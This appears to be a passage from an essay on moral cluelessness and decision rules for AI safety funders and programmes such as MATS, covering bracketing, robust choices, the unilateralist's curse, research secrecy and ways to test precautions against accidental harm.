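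A competition this August invited people to refute him. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, report that it attracted 76 essays, but that the judges did not change their minds significantly and withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. All three judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had published work that takes cluelessness seriously, so their verdict is weak evidence that the essays failed.

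The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, shows that some options can be ruled out even when the range of probabilities is wide. Suppose staying at an AI company is worth +10 if its safety work succeeds and −10 if it doesn't, and campaigning for a pause is worth the opposite. A third option is worth −1 in both cases. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two averages zero in both cases, so it beats the third. Clifton called the argument neat but was not persuaded that it should guide decisions. He gave the example of staying at a fairly responsible AI company, which could be the best option on one set of probabilities and terrible on another.

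### What each way of deciding costs

Organisations have to decide even while philosophers disagree. The simplest way is for each person to settle on a best-guess probability, calculate the expected value and act on it. Greaves considers this approach and allows that it may be right in the end. Writing the guess down also lets others challenge it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that a question can be very hard and still allow a reasonable judgement.

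This is a good defence of guessing about effects that someone will eventually observe, such as where fellows work in two years' time, because the guesser can find out how wrong they were and do better next time. It is a weaker defence of guessing about total consequences, because the guesser never learns the result. Two grantmakers with the same evidence might put p at 0.4 per cent and 0.6 per cent without either making an error, and the programme's funding would then depend on which of them read the application.

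Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, proposed a compromise that keeps the range but allows degrees of preference. One formula he gave is

strength of preference = difference between the midpoints of the two ranges ÷ sum of half their widths

If p is between 0.1 and 0.7 per cent, the training programme's value has a midpoint of +2 and a half-width of 6. Cancelling it has a value of exactly zero, so the score is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, which mildly favours going ahead. If p could be as high as 1.1 per cent, the score becomes −2 ÷ 10 = −0.2, which mildly favours cancelling. The decision therefore depends on the top of the range, and Clifton's objection was that nobody can say where such a range ends.

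Another approach is to ignore the effects that nobody can judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common intuition into a formal theory. In its simplified version of Mogensen's example, nets do 10 units of good for one child and a wish does 1 unit for another. Future generations either lose 100 units or gain 50. The chance of the loss is 30 per cent after a wish and anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent after the nets. The expected total is therefore 6 for the wish and between −60 and +15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations and compares 10 with 1, which favours the nets.

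Bracketing severely weakens the case for AI safety work, because much of that case rests on the future people the work might protect. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term. A fellowship would then have to be compared with mosquito nets on how much it helps people now and soon. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years could still defend the fellowship on those terms, but only if they aren't clueless about its effect on that danger.

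Bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues describe a version for sequences of choices that stops someone from exploiting this. DiGiovanni, one of those colleagues, now doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing will guide action at all. He says that bed nets would be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that it remains unclear how those effects balance.

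Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that uncertainty about the far future doesn't undermine work on AI risk. As quoted by Kollin and colleagues, they don't think a reasonable range of probabilities would include one at which this work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider that overconfident, because drawing attention to a catastrophic risk can give malicious people ideas. Early warnings about AI also helped inspire AI companies, which is a more concrete reason to take possible negative effects seriously.

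The remaining approach is to choose options that are good under many different assumptions. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014), a reply to Lenman, argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. Suppose a large recruitment drive is worth +100 if new recruits do little to speed up AI and −60 if they do a lot, while training in computer security is worth +15 or +5 in those same two cases. A cautious funder would choose the training because it does some good either way.

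If the two assumptions are equally likely, the recruitment drive averages +20 and the training only +10, so a cautious funder who chooses the training gives up half the expected benefit. Mogensen thinks that always choosing the option with the best worst case would be more pessimistic than rationality requires. An option may also look safe only because nobody has thought hard about how it could go wrong. For example, Anthropic's founders did their early research on scaling partly for safety reasons.

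An organisation could act on its best guesses where it will see the results and can change course, and look for robust options where a mistake would be permanent.

### Rules for limiting accidental harm

80,000 Hours' advice on accidental harm follows similar reasoning. The charity recommends getting guidance from experienced people, avoiding projects beyond one's abilities, and being especially careful with steps that are hard to reverse. This advice is useful to someone who can't estimate p, because it can limit the damage. If precautions cut the possible harm of the training programme from 2,000 units to 200, the programme is worth running as long as p is below 5 per cent. Ruling out a higher risk would then take 59 programmes without a disaster, instead of 598.

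An organisation could partly check whether the advice works by recording experienced people's objections before each project starts and comparing them with what later goes wrong. If projects that drew serious warnings fail no more often than the rest, the warnings aren't much use. This would test the advisers on ordinary failures, which are common enough to compare, but not on the rare disasters that matter most.

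The need to consult others is greatest when several organisations could each act alone. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it is good. If their errors are independent and one funder is enough, the chance that somebody pays for it is

1 − 0.9¹³ = 75 per cent

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. The project goes ahead on the judgement of whoever is most optimistic, even if everyone is sincere and fairly careful. Requiring three funders to agree would cut the chance of it going ahead to 13 per cent. Giving every funder a veto would reduce that chance almost to zero, but if each funder has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly rejecting a good project, the veto would also block 75 per cent of good projects.

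The actual risk is probably below 75 per cent, because funders talk to each other and Coefficient Giving supplies more than half the money. But talking to each other also tends to lead funders to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between strangers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel on disputed grants is a sensible precaution if its members record their views before they hear anyone else's. The fund could test the panel by funding a random few of the low-risk proposals it rejects and checking whether they do worse than those it favours.

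Selective publication means withholding research that might help people build more powerful AI. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Secrecy limits spillovers, but it also stops other safety researchers from using the work or finding errors in it. Funders also find the organisation harder to evaluate, because they see few results and can't easily tell caution from lack of progress.

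It is easier to find out whether secrecy gains any time. A researcher could deposit a dated copy of each withheld result with a trusted third party, who would record when somebody else published the same idea. If others usually publish within three months, withholding a result gains at most three months, but it may gain much more if they take three years. The records would not show what safety researchers could have done with the results in the meantime.

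MATS scholars could harm the field by joining AI companies' capabilities teams or by copying their mentors' mistakes, and MATS has tried to prevent both. In 2023 it accepted that field-building could weaken the field's thinking by adding naive or overly deferential people. A month into the in-person programme, scholars had to submit a plan that named the danger they were working on and explained how their research would reduce it. MATS ran seminars with opposing views and told scholars to learn their mentors' ideas without deferring to them. Scholars usually shared an office with others who had the same mentor, but MATS tried to mix the groups in housing and discussions. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* also mentions that several scholars changed mentors during the programme when their interests diverged.

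MATS could test some of these measures with the people it already has. It could randomly assign scholars to mixed or unmixed housing, ask them and their mentors the same questions about AI risk at the start and end of the programme, and see which group moved closer to its mentors' views. It could also score applicants' motivation, seal the scores, and compare them with the applicants' jobs five years later.

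That second study is feasible because careers in capabilities are much more common than disasters. MATS has had 446 fellows, of whom perhaps 10 per cent work on capabilities. If MATS had scored all of them for motivation, it could compare the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half. With about 220 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference if 6 per cent of one group and 14 per cent of the other worked on capabilities. A clear difference would show that the scores help to predict who goes into capabilities work, but not whether excluding low scorers prevents any harm, since some of them might do that work even if MATS rejected them.

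Bergal, at Coefficient Giving, thinks the benefits of field-building outweigh its harms, such as misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience. She expects most projects to do much more good than harm if "thoughtful, high-context individuals" run them, meaning people who know the field well. She recommends judging each intervention by its effect on a specific group of people.

The advice to judge projects separately is good for common harms, because funders can check whether a video misled its viewers or a workshop put people off. The condition about who runs a project is harder to test, because after a failure funders are tempted to decide that the people responsible were not so thoughtful. To test it, they would need to rate applicants' judgement before awarding grants, and then check whether highly rated people caused fewer problems.

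Rare harms are easy to miss when grantmakers look at one project at a time. A 0.4 per cent chance of disaster may seem too small to discuss in a single application. But if a funder supports 200 such projects and their risks are independent, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of them causes a disaster. The portfolio could still be worth funding. In the training example, it would produce 2,000 units of benefit against 1,600 units of expected harm. If the true risk were 0.6 per cent, the expected harm would be 2,400 units, which is more than the benefit, but each application would look much the same.
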